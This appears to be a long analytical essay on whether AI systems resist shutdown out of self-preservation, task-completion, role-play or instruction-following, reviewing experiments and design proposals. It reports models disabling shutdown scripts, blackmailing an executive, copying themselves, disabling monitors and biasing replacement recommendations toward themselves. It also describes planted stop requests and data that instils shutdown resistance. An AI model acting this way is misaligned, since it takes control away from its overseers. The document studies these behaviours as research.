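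The critic's reply is convincing for an agent that judges the future by its present goal, as the coffee robot's planning software does. Another participant in the discussion describes an agent that instead judges each future moment by the goal it will have then. Such an agent would not protect its present goal, and would adopt a very easy one if it could. So the instrumental view predicts resistance to retraining only from the first kind of agent. One of the paper's authors accepts that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, and describes the paper's target as narrow.

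An agent that judges by its present goal may still change that goal. Bostrom's example is an agent that adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, and lets others verify this, because nobody would otherwise make deals with it. A single case in which an agent accepts retraining therefore doesn't refute the instrumental view. It would be stronger evidence against the view if agents with unfinished tasks regularly accepted the loss of their goals but fought shutdown when a trusted replacement was ready.

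### What one act of resistance can show

Suppose an agent halfway through a task disables the script that would have shut it down. Any of the four systems in the table could have done this. The agent may value its own continuation, want to finish the task, be acting as a threatened character would, or be following an instruction to finish that it took to be more important than the instruction to stop.

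Suppose an observer thinks the intrinsic and instrumental explanations of self-preservation are equally likely, and each makes resistance to shutdown 90 percent likely when the agent's task is unfinished and there is no replacement. Seeing the agent resist then doesn't change the odds between them. If a perfect replacement is ready, the instrumental explanation might make resistance only 10 percent likely, while the intrinsic explanation still makes it 90 percent likely. Resistance would then shift the odds to nine to one in favour of the intrinsic explanation.

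But the agent acts on its own estimate of $q$, which may differ from the experimenter's. If it thinks the replacement has only an even chance of delivering the coffee, it expects to lose 0.05 from being shut down and will resist even with $S = 0$. An experimenter would therefore have to check whether the agent believed the replacement would deliver the coffee, and repeat the test with different tasks and wordings.

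An agent's stated reasons for avoiding shutdown don't show which view fits it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained on text arguing against shutdown on practical grounds, such as unfinished work and lost context. In one test, a user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, and the model recommended keeping itself available during a migration because of what it had learned while troubleshooting. An agent with an instrumental motive might say the same, but this model had learned that kind of argument from its training text.

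Chin attributes the observed shutdown resistance to the pursuit of goals, combined with tools and awareness of the situation, rather than to a survival instinct. That may be correct, but resistance alone doesn't establish it. Uuk and colleagues more cautiously conclude that the studies they reviewed cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler behaviour that the test scenarios trigger, and that role-playing and instruction-following remain possible explanations.

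## What shutdown and replacement experiments show

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues there gave models maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. If the model still answered later problems, the researchers counted the run as resistance. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents.

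### An unfinished list of problems

When not instructed to allow shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it 88 to 95 percent of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Both intrinsic and instrumental self-preservation predict resistance when a task is unfinished and no replacement is ready, so we can learn little about motive from the high rate alone.

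Schlatter and colleagues also tried telling the models to allow the shutdown. In an early round that Chin describes, o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without this instruction and in 7 of 100 with it. In the larger study, the instruction reduced resistance to 2 percent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the researchers said that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. When they added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent.

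Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, than when it was in the user's message. This was surprising because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight. Such differences may explain why accounts of the study disagree. Chin puts Grok 4 at about 90 percent even under the strengthened wording, and *The Law of Stop* gives a top rate of 97 percent for models explicitly told to allow shutdown.

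The results for o3 and GPT-5 are evidence against these models putting much weight on their own continuation, because a sentence in a prompt would not make continuing less valuable to a system that values it for its own sake. The models might still give it a small weight that a clear instruction easily outweighs. Grok 4's 72 percent is harder to interpret, because a strong attachment to either the task or staying on would produce it.

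Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind asked in 2025 whether the models had simply received conflicting orders. They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in Palisade's environment and concluded that it was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. It often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. When they stated plainly that complying with shutdown came first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

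Two of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's variations test the predictions in the previous section. In one, they asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, and the models always complied. In the other, as Thorstad reports, they told the models that the shutdown would erase them so that a more capable system could replace them, and the models again did not resist. Intrinsic self-preservation predicts resistance in both cases. Acceptance fits a system that values only its task, provided it expected the new system to continue the task, and it also fits a tool that follows clear instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not rule out self-preservation, but they think the behavior in Palisade's environment has too many other possible explanations to be good evidence for it.

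Palisade's team partly agrees with this. They say they never claimed that the models had a survival drive, and the journal version of their paper is called *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. But they dispute that clarifying the instruction solves the problem, because a nearly identical clarification did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested.

One of Palisade's own conditions seems to support the opposite view. According to Chin, models resisted more when they received a message that they would never run again, and Palisade called this survival behaviour. The label fits a system that values its own continuation, since it would prefer a pause to a permanent end. But the message also makes the task less likely to be finished. Suppose the coffee robot faces a 10 percent chance of shutdown, and has an even chance of being restarted in time to deliver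 the coffee. It then expects to lose 0.05 by leaving the switch alone. If nobody will ever restart it, it expects to lose 0.10. If disabling the switch would itself lose it 0.07, the robot would resist only in the second case, even though it places no value on its own existence. A model that imitates human writing might also resist more because "never again" sounds like death. Giving models the same message after they had finished their work would be more informative.

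Researchers can also test the task's influence by varying how strongly the prompt emphasises it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Chin reports that when o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages saying that its developers would soon replace it, it tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 percent of tests. It tried to disable a system that was monitoring it in about 5 percent of tests with the strong wording and under 1 percent without it. We would expect this drop if the assigned goal were the main cause of the behaviour, but a model that just followed instructions energetically would show the same pattern.

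### An equally good successor

Replacement is a better test than interruption, because an equally good successor removes the instrumental reason to resist but not the intrinsic one.

In a 2025 Anthropic study of what it called agentic misalignment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put sixteen models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company and gave each an ordinary business task. Each model learned from the emails that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down later that day. Leading models blackmailed him in 79 to 96 percent of runs, according to *The Law of Stop*. In a deliberately extreme version, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life. The researchers had removed less harmful ways for the models to reach their goals, and had not seen such behaviour in real use.

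In the main version, a model faced both the threat of replacement and a conflict between its assigned goal and the company's plans, and either could have given it a reason to act. Lynch and colleagues therefore ran a version without the conflict, in which the emails said that the replacement model had the same goals and would perform better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail.

This looks like the behavior of a system that values its own continuation, and some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that losing them must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or pointed out that they could not verify the claim about the new model's goals. A model that doubts its successor has an instrumental reason to resist replacement, even if the successor is good. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of an inherent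 wish to continue, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

Imitation is a serious rival to all three. A threatened employee who discovers the boss's secret shortly before being fired is a stock situation in fiction, and a model trained on fiction has learned how the scene usually continues. Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. This result does not exclude imitation, because a model could play a desperate character even in a situation that it takes to be real.

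Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) ran a less dramatic test in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave each model the benchmark scores of two AI systems, one in use at a company and one that might replace it. The candidate was always better on average, by up to five percentage points. The model judged each case twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. If it considers only the company's results, it should make the same recommendation both times. It might reasonably think a one-point gain too small to justify the trouble of switching, but that reason applies equally in both roles.

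The researchers define a model's self-preservation rate as the share of cases in which it recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, and installing the new one when it plays the new one. Across 1,000 computer-generated scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had rates above 40 percent. Grok-4-fast had the highest rate at 77.7 percent, GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest at 3.5 percent.

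Chance does not explain the pattern. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25 percent, since it would make each choice half the time, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25 percent of the time. Most of the models for which Migliarini and colleagues give a breakdown did that in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

The models favoured themselves most when the difference in scores was small. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that the new system was better on all four tests, then decided to argue for keeping the old one by citing stability and integration costs, neither of which the prompt had mentioned.

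To find out which role distorted the answers, Migliarini and colleagues had the models judge the same scenarios as outsiders. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed with the outside judgement at 0.73 when it played the candidate and −0.36 when it played the system in use. For this model, the distortion came mainly from playing the system that faced replacement. In a variant where the old system was more likely to produce malicious or vulnerable code, six models still had rates between 31 and 78 percent.

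These results are hard to reconcile with a model that wants only what is good for the company. They do not fit a stable desire to continue very well either, because the rates changed a lot with the wording and the amount of reasoning. An instruction to accept replacement cut Qwen3-30B-Instruct's rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent. The smaller Qwen3-8B's rate was 85.6 percent when it answered at once and 41.6 percent when it reasoned first. If a model valued its own survival, more time to think should have helped it argue for itself. Models may instead treat a role such as "the system in use" as a part to play, and argue for it as a job applicant would. Thinking for longer may let them set the part aside, or notice that someone is testing them.

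Calling the candidate a "competitor" raised the same model's rate by about five points, and describing it as a fine-tuned version of the old model lowered the rate by about nine. The rate for the version of the model that reasons first dropped more, by 16.5 points, but it also varied by about 15 points from run to run. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in identity. The drops could also occur because a fine-tuned version is more likely to share the old system's goals, which an agent protecting its goal would look for, or because it might be easier to install.

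Real product names produced a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 percent of trials, but endorsed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 percent, even though Claude's scores were better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault of consenting to nearly any replacement, including some with lower scores. An agent that values self-preservation only as a means should refuse a worse successor, so Claude's very low self-preservation rate may reflect deference as much as good judgement.

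The models in the role-swap test only recommended keeping or replacing a system, and had no way to prevent a replacement.

### Protecting another model

A being concerned for its own survival has no obvious reason to protect another system. If a model does protect one, its behaviour in shutdown tests may have little to do with concern for its own survival.

Yujin Potter and colleagues at the University of California studied whether AI models protect one another in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the models did, and did so more when they knew that other models were present in the scenario. That increase is partly to be expected, since a model can't protect a peer it doesn't know about. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this behavior from human data, since people protect their families and sometimes strangers. They also consider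 a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

Self-interest can't be entirely ruled out. Animals sometimes die for their relatives, and a model might protect a peer to get help later. The motive could also be instrumental, if the model's task depends on the other system. Imitation of human writing could lead a model to protect a peer without either motive, but it could equally have explained models abandoning one another, since stories contain plenty of betrayal.

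An experimenter could separate these explanations by independently varying whether the task needs the other model and whether the notice describes the shutdown in technical terms or as a death. If a model protected its peer in every condition, it might have learned a general aversion to harming other agents. Such an aversion could be a real behavioural goal without being a concern for the model's own life.

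A little evidence suggests that models may treat their own shutdown differently from another system's. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) asked a very small model to choose between stopping a process and keeping it running. The process was the model itself in half of the shutdown scenarios and something else in the other half. Davaripour then tried to push the model towards "stop" by altering its internal activity. This worked in only four scenarios, all of which involved the model's own shutdown. If both kinds of scenario had been equally likely to change, all four would involve the model itself about one time in sixteen, so the result could easily be luck.

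### What training text can produce

Explanations based on imitation need evidence that text has this effect. Two studies from 2026 show that it does, at least for what models say.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, the July study whose models learned to argue against shutdown, trained a small model on three versions of the text. The first was a set of answers that another model was prompted to write. In the second, that model rewrote the answers to make the reasons for continuing more explicit and to carry them through the whole reply. The rewritten answer to "Are you alive?", for example, said that the model was not alive in the biological sense, then explained why its operation mattered and what people would lose if it stopped. The third version removed the model's first-person stake but still recommended continuation on practical grounds.

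The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement, migration and similar events. A second model talked to each trained model for up to eight turns, and a judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. Models trained on the text with the most explicit first-person reasons scored highest. The results show that a model can learn from examples to argue for its own continuation, and can do so in situations the examples did not cover. Since the third version of the text also argued for continuation, the comparison does not show the effect of training on text with no such reasons.

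These models had simply read a few more arguments, which the researchers had written on purpose. Outside the test conversations, nobody had given the models a task that shutdown would interrupt, and nothing about their organisation had changed in a way that would lead an enactivist to say they now had a life to lose. The study does not establish how much self-preserving text the developers of commercial models include unintentionally.

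*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* describes an automated search for sets of training examples that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in some unrelated way. The search found 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. A typical set has only about 150 questions and answers. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the sets predicted the side effect correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A developer could therefore train shutdown resistance into a model without noticing anything wrong with the data.

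Training text can also make blackmail less likely. In one test, Claude's blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent after Anthropic trained it on explanations of AI safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Chin adds that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. If training on different stories changes the behaviour this much, imitation is probably part of the cause. But the training also included principles, which could have taught the model to put less weight on its task or more on obeying people, so the improvement doesn't prove that the original behaviour was role-play.

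The evidence for imitation doesn't rule out goals, because a model may learn from text how a threatened character behaves and then use what it has learned to finish a job. Reinforcement learning could add to the effect. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that training on maths and coding problems rewards models for getting round obstacles, so they may treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle. If so, the same rewards would teach a model both to solve problems and to resist shutdown.

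### Requests to stop during ordinary work

The experiments so far mostly used situations that researchers had invented to provoke a reaction. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) instead used recordings of agents doing ordinary programming work. The researchers inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. They used tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and real conversations between developers and coding agents from a collection called SWE-chat. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. Elliott Thornley, whose theorem the previous section described, is a co-author.

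An agent that reads web pages and files has to be careful about messages telling it to stop, because an attacker may have planted them. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the models a way to check whether a request carried the operator's signature. With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 percent on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent in all three settings.

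Before adding the check, the researchers ran a smaller set of tests without it and also hid false stop requests in files and query results. The right response to those requests was to carry on.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
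| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The table's figures are all for Terminal-Bench. Fable 5 ignored 23 percent of the unsigned requests but always stopped when it could check who had sent them, and a planted request stopped it only once. Some of what looks like shutdown resistance may therefore be sensible caution about requests from unverified senders. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which looks very obedient in the first two columns, would be easy for an attacker to switch off.

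Caution does not explain every failure to comply. In about 61 percent of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had already checked the signature and found it genuine. In one case on the benchmarks, Kimi verified a request and then asked for a delay because its finished work was "unsubmitted". In another, Kimi received a message that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must terminate immediately, and took this as a reason to finish quickly.

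These replies fit a system that values its task, and so does the effect of cancelling the task. In all three settings, non-compliance was lowest when a message said that the team had cancelled the work and would not use the changes. An agent that valued its own continuation would have had at least as much reason to carry on after this message as after the others. The comparison is imperfect because the cancellation message, unlike most of the others, did not order the model to terminate.

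Biyani and colleagues also sorted the reasons the models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request seemed suspicious (39 percent). Another 24 percent of responses gave no justification, and 22 percent put the task first. On SWE-bench, 52 percent gave no justification. A wish to go on existing is not among the main categories, although up to 17 percent of responses fell under "other". Stated reasons are weak evidence, and in most cases of non-compliance on the two benchmarks, the agent just issued its next command without refusing or asking for more time.

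Failing to stop in the middle of a task is very different from blackmail. The agent may be defending its goal, or it may only be continuing a pattern of work, as someone absorbed in a repair might not look up when spoken to. The immediate result is the same for the operator, but an agent that is only continuing its work is less likely to plan ahead to resist the next attempt to stop it.

### How much weight the experiments can bear

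Thorstad accepts that some present systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless people intervene. He objects to the further step, from there to the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. He has four reasons for thinking that Palisade's study gives this claim little support:

- The task involved no significant harm to anyone.
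- It was a single study of a single task.
- Once the models had an instruction to allow shutdown, most of the problem lay with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4.
- Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance in three models by making the instructions clearer.

Later work has weakened the second of these. Chin reports that a robot Palisade tested in December 2025 also resisted shutdown at times, even when instructed to allow it. *ShutdownMod* then found some non-compliance across 150 tasks and sessions. But the study also supports Thorstad's third point. Grok 4.6, a successor to the model that resisted most in Palisade's tests, ignored at most 0.4 percent of requests in any setting when it could check the signature. The tests are too different to compare directly, but they show no sign of a tendency that must grow as models become more capable.

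His first objection does not apply to the experiments by Lynch and colleagues, in which models were willing to do serious harm, but those experiments relied on fictional scenarios. Raising the stakes tends to make a scenario less believable, so experimenters who keep it believable usually end up studying something minor, like an agent that wants to submit its code before it stops.

Palisade's researchers argue that anyone who searches long enough can find wording that removes a particular behaviour. They say they found shutdown resistance in about the second thing they tried, so it was not a rare result that took thousands of attempts to produce. They concede that they still cannot explain exactly when and why it occurs.

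One of the two DeepMind researchers later distinguished a narrow and a general form of instrumental convergence. In the narrow form, a model has a task from its user, sees that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, and so resists shutdown. In the general form, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. He thinks the Palisade results fit the narrow form completely and are no evidence for the general one. He also finds the narrow form much less frightening, because a model that takes its goals from the prompt can also take limits from it, such as an instruction that shutdown overrides everything else.

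Critics of this view reply that the instrumental argument only ever needed the narrow form. A model that concluded anew in every session that staying on would help with its task would behave much like one with a permanent drive to preserve itself. An explicit order may stop it from protecting itself, but many other unwanted steps would also help with a long task, and nobody can list them all in a prompt. *The Law of Stop* makes the related point that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

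They disagree about whether people will be able to state the limits on a goal as easily as the goal itself. If people can, clear instructions will prevent most shutdown resistance. The evidence so far is mixed. Clear wording almost eliminated resistance in Palisade's environment, while Lynch and colleagues found that an instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it. *ShutdownMod* can't settle this because it covers only goals given to the model in the conversation. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model pursuing an unwanted goal left over from training might resist more. They also note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on their tests.

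The October review by Uuk and colleagues assesses the quality of the evidence. Three of the reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. No study of any of the eight properties they examined did well on the last of these. Their "weakly plausible" rating for self-preservation rests on a few studies in narrow settings. They suspect that their sample overrepresents striking results, because they chose studies partly for their influence and null results attract less attention.

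The instrumental argument applies only to an agent with some model of its own shutdown. Uuk and colleagues also rated situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and judged it "weakly implausible" on the evidence up to mid-2025, because the most careful study they found counted against it. A model without much of this awareness could still write what a threatened employee would write, but it would have trouble planning around a real shutdown. The rating depends on how strictly one scores the studies, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

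People who take the experiments seriously can accept most of this. The rating is weak because the tests were flawed, not because careful tests looked for self-preservation and found none. Some of the flaws can be fixed. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The programming benchmarks scored above 0.9, so a model could probably tell that they were tests. The SWE-chat conversations averaged 0.79 even with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave to transcripts from real use. A model would have found it hard to tell the SWE-chat tests from ordinary work, and three of the seven models still sometimes failed to stop.

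Other flaws may be permanent. To find out how a capable agent behaves when it can prevent its own shutdown and believes the threat is real, someone would have to give it that ability outside a simulation. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties this way. The break-in at Hugging Face was real, but the agents there were not facing shutdown, so it doesn't show how they would respond to that threat.

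## Whether giving machines something to lose would reduce the risk

If nothing matters to present machines because they have nothing to lose, engineers could try to build machines that have something to lose. Some researchers recommend this as a route to safer AI because they expect that a machine whose existence was at risk would come to care about itself, and then about people. Others think such a machine would be more dangerous than present ones, and one recent proposal is to make AI systems indifferent to whether they continue to exist.

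### From vulnerability to care

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed machines that regulate their own internal condition, as animals do, and have something like feelings about how they are faring. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025), by Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues including Damasio and Rousse, develops a similar idea in terms of reinforcement learning.

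The proposal has two conditions, both named after ideas in Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that an agent's sensors, motors and policy for choosing actions are part of its surroundings, so events can damage or improve them. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent must keep spending energy to avoid drifting into a state it can never leave. A video-game agent that restarts after each death does not meet this second condition.

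A care-home robot that lifts residents out of bed might have a battery that runs down, joints that wear and cameras that get dirty. It could charge itself and fit new parts from a store cupboard, but if it waited too long it would be unable to reach the cupboard, so it would have to predict how well it would hold up. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that changes in this prediction could be the basis of good and bad feelings. If the robot predicted that it would hold up badly and couldn't quickly fix the problem, this would amount to stress and would prompt it to revise its plans or its picture of the world.

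They describe three ways this concern might spread to others. The robot already has a model of its own body, and it might reuse the model to understand the residents, so that what is good for them starts to overlap with what is good for it. It might last longer by pooling resources and information with others. And since it can't last for ever, it might also try to preserve other beings who will outlive it.

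Cannon, who with Müller argued that a general intelligence could question its goals, makes a similar recommendation in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks a machine that would solve climate change by getting rid of humanity doesn't find the same things relevant as we do. In his view, what a being values depends on what is relevant to it, which depends on what kind of being it is. He concludes that beings of a similar kind will share values, so we should make AI as much like ourselves as possible. It would need a body, a natural and social environment, tools that extend its reach, and the precarious, self-maintaining organisation of a living thing.

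### Caring about oneself and caring about others

The step from self-concern to concern for others is the weakest part of these proposals. Suppose that lifting a heavy resident wears the robot's joints and reduces its own expected health by 0.1, but improves hers by 0.5. Let $k$ be the weight the robot gives to her health compared with its own. It helps her if

$$0.5k > 0.1,$$

which means that $k$ has to be more than 0.2. The robot's vulnerability explains why the 0.1 matters to it. Having a body like hers might help it to estimate the 0.5. But neither of these determines $k$. A torturer also uses his knowledge of what it is like to have a body, and his $k$ is negative.

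Cooperation can partly replace $k$. If there is an even chance that the resident will return the favour, and the favour is worth 0.3 to the robot, then the robot gains 0.15 on average from helping her and loses 0.1, so it helps even if $k$ is zero. But a dying resident can't return the favour, so this robot would have the least reason to help the people who need it most.

A wish to outlast its own death wouldn't necessarily make a mortal robot safer either, because the robot might satisfy that wish by building more robots. People satisfy it by raising children and planting trees, but also by founding dynasties and building monuments to themselves.

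Animals are the best evidence we have about vulnerable, mortal beings, and their concern for others is selective. A female octopus eats crabs, which are as mortal as she is, but guards her eggs until she dies. Evolution gave her a high $k$ for the eggs and none for the crabs. Vulnerability may partly explain why animals care about anything, but it doesn't explain whom they care about.

Christov-Moore and colleagues report no simulation of their own. They list ways to build one, such as making a simulated agent's eyesight depend on its energy or letting its motors weaken with use. They leave it to later work to determine whether reliable concern for others would emerge from embodiment alone.

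They also expect vulnerable agents to seek control. An agent is more likely to meet its future needs if it has influence over what happens. Researchers call this influence empowerment, and an agent in a state it can never leave has none. This is close to Turner and colleagues' account of power. So in this proposal, the drive for control that people worried about AI risk regard as the danger is part of how an agent comes to care. The paper acknowledges that empowerment can be zero-sum, since an agent that forces another to serve it gains power at the other's expense. Whether agents cooperate or dominate would depend on their circumstances and on what the other agents were like.

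Cannon's argument has a similar gap. Beings of the same kind may value the same kinds of thing without wanting the same outcome. Kant tells a story in which King Francis I of France says that he and his rival, the emperor Charles V, agree completely because they both want Milan. If a robot needs electricity as badly as the residents need heating, then in a power cut they will all find the generator relevant, but they may compete for its power.

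Cannon acknowledges that similarity doesn't guarantee alignment, since human beings are very like one another and have still built nuclear weapons. He expects similarity to provide a shared sense of what the problem is. That would help in a case like that of King Midas, who starved because he got the golden touch he had asked for. A machine that knew hunger might have asked him how he would eat. But this shared sense would prevent misunderstandings, not conflicts of interest. Cannon also notes that the more a machine resembles us, the more it loses the advantages of being a tireless machine.

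### Machines with interests of their own

In July 2026 Blake Elias, a friend of Rousse, raised a related worry with him by text message and then wrote a post about it. Rousse reports in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* that Elias worries that machines able to care "might not care about the same things we care about", even though he finds it natural to say that of course we should build them. Such machines might stop acting as though they cared about our requests, and we might then find that they cared about neither the requests nor us.

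This worry is difficult for Rousse because it concerns the ability to ask why a goal is worth pursuing, which he finds missing in the paperclip maximiser. A care robot with this ability could see that a target for the number of residents lifted per hour was making the residents miserable, and ignore the target. But it could also ask why it should spend its short working life lifting people, and find no satisfying answer. Rousse called Elias's framing of the issue extremely useful and promised a fuller response.

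In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) accepts that truly motivated AI would raise worries about self-interested agents, but thinks people could deal with those worries. Parents and cultures pass on values to children, and in Kiefer's view, instilling values makes sense only for a being capable of valuing something. On this view, training can change what a machine does if it can't value anything, but can't give it values.

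What the robot does matters more urgently to the resident in the care home than what it values. If training makes it handle her gently in every situation, she is safe even if the robot values nothing. Kiefer could answer that training without real values is likely to fail in some situation nobody thought of, much as Spivak's hospital computer accepts the sound of a heartbeat in place of a living patient. But upbringing fails too, even with children who already share most of our needs and many of our dispositions.

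Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, accepts much of the enactivist account of how organisms differ from machines, and argues that the serious threat is a machine with biological-style agency, which captures energy from its surroundings, maintains itself and reproduces. Such a machine would not have to be clever, since smallpox and zebra mussels have done enormous damage without intelligence. Hossaini argues that a machine like a crude robot from 1998, whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects, could cause widespread harm if it could also produce its own replacements.

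Froese and Ziemke set out requirements for machines that produce and maintain their own identity. Hossaini wants engineering standards that keep machines from meeting those requirements. The standards would restrict machines from harvesting energy directly from the environment. Inspectors would audit the energy use of digital systems for signs that something had begun to sustain itself, and contain it with methods from epidemic control.

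One advantage of these measures is that an inspector can measure a flow of energy, whereas nobody knows how to measure concern. But the restriction on harvesting would apply to a solar-powered weather station and not to a software agent whose owner pays its electricity bill. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't harvest any energy, because they used computers that people kept running for them. A coffee robot that disabled its off switch while plugged into the wall wouldn't harvest any either. Hossaini is right that agency can be dangerous without much intelligence, but a dangerous agent doesn't have to resemble an organism.

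Someone who wanted to build vulnerable machines could accept most of Hossaini's warning and design them without the ability to reproduce. Zebra mussels are a menace because they multiply, which a single robot that repairs its own joints would not do. Kiefer gives another reason to think machines with real motives would spread slowly. In Kiefer's view, their hardware and software would have to be inseparable, so the program would die with the machine. Nobody could then quickly copy a successful machine's program onto many servers.

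### A second reason to resist shutdown

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a formula that shows how an engineer might add self-maintenance to a machine's objectives:

$$r_t = r_{\text{task}}(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, c_H(v_t)$$

The first term is the reward for the task, given the situation $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The variables in $v_t$ describe the machine's internal condition, such as its charge and temperature. The penalty $c_H$ rises as they move outside their preferred ranges, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gets. Suppose the care robot gets a reward of 1 for each resident it lifts, and the weighted penalty is 2 when its battery is at 10 percent. Lifting one more resident would then give it 1 − 2 = −1, so it does better to charge. Candia-Rivera presents this as a method of control and does not claim that the machine would feel anything.

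A machine with needs doesn't automatically have a reason to survive. If the robot receives neither reward nor penalty while it is off, being shut down can be better for it than staying on. On a quiet night with nobody to lift and a slightly low battery, staying on might bring a penalty of 0.1 an hour, while being off would bring none. To give the robot a reason to avoid shutdown, the designer has to count being off as a bad condition or reward the robot for every hour it spends in a good one.

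The proposals for vulnerable machines call for an agent that works to stay out of a state from which it cannot return. Such an agent has a motive to preserve itself that doesn't depend on its task. A coffee robot that puts enough weight on its own continuation will still resist shutdown after it has delivered the coffee, and giving it a different task, or none, won't change this.

Kiefer points out that the needs of organisms have limits. A "paperclip stabilizer" that tries to keep 500 paperclips in a tray is less alarming than a machine that tries to make as many as possible, and a robot with a charged battery doesn't need more electricity. This is a good reply to the fear that a machine would acquire resources without limit, but a weaker one to the fear that it would resist shutdown, because a need that is limited in amount can still continue indefinitely. A robot that must keep its charge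 between 20 and 80 percent for as long as possible has a reason to protect its future electricity supply and to prevent people from unplugging it.

The designer could make the robot care only about its condition over the next hour. It would then have little reason to protect itself against a shutdown planned for tomorrow. But it would also have little reason to replace a joint that will fail next week, and the designer gave it needs so that it would look after itself over the long term.

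### Designing for indifference

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, recommends building systems that place no value on their own continued existence. Mao bases this on clinical accounts of people who have stopped valuing their own lives, but leaves out the suffering and does not present the state as desirable for people.

The definition compares two possible states of the world, $s$ and $s'$, that differ only in whether the agent is running. Let $G$ measure how far the agent's final goal is achieved and let $U$ measure everything the agent values. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

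$$U(s) - U(s') = G(s) - G(s').$$

The agent then values running exactly as much as running contributes to the goal. The original coffee robot already meets this definition, because it values only coffee. It still disables its off switch when no replacement is available.

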